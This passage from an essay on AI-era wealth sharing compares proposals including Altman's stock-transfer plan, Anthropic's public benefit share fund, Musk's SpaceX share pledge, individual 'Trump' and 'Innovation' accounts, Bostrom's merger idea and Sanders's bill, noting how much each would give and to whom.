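Under another of Altman's plans, six large technology companies would give the US government 5% of their stock, worth about $800 billion. Steven Hill and Menke object in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita* that the government would gradually spend this fund. If it sold a tenth of the original shares each year and they gained 10% annually, it would raise about $1.4 trillion over ten years and then have nothing left. They prefer a permanent fund like Norway's, whose investments now contribute more to the national budget than oil does. Altman's plan secures an amount, while a permanent fund could preserve a share if it reinvested enough.

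Some companies and their owners have also made promises. In October 2026 Anthropic said it would put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, which might make payments to particular groups of people, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). The board could add another 2% of shares for each 50% rise in the company's value, so the fund's share might grow with the company. But the board doesn't have to add anything, shareholders still have to approve the plan, and Anthropic has not said who would control the fund, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026). The same week Elon Musk promised every American child one share in SpaceX, worth about $150. TechRadar's *AI companies don't know how to fix the problems they're creating* expresses doubt that he will deliver. Even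 if he does, each child will have a small asset with no guaranteed future value.

Other plans give people individual accounts. A US law of 2025 created "Trump accounts", which start with $1,000 from the government for children born from 2025 to 2028. *Innovation Accounts should do for the potential AI job wipeout* (Sarah Cannon, 2026) proposes a version for adults that would hold technology stocks. Both would turn people with no capital into owners, but they guarantee no share of total wealth, and an account that holds only public companies would miss the growth of private ones. A 2025 proposal by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which Trammell and Patel discuss, would address the second problem by merging the leading AI projects into a few very large companies whose shares anyone could buy, though people without savings would still need money to buy them.

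Most of these plans also cover only Americans. Sanders's bill would give each American just over $1,000 a year, or $350 billion in total. The same money would come to about $43 per person if the whole world shared it.
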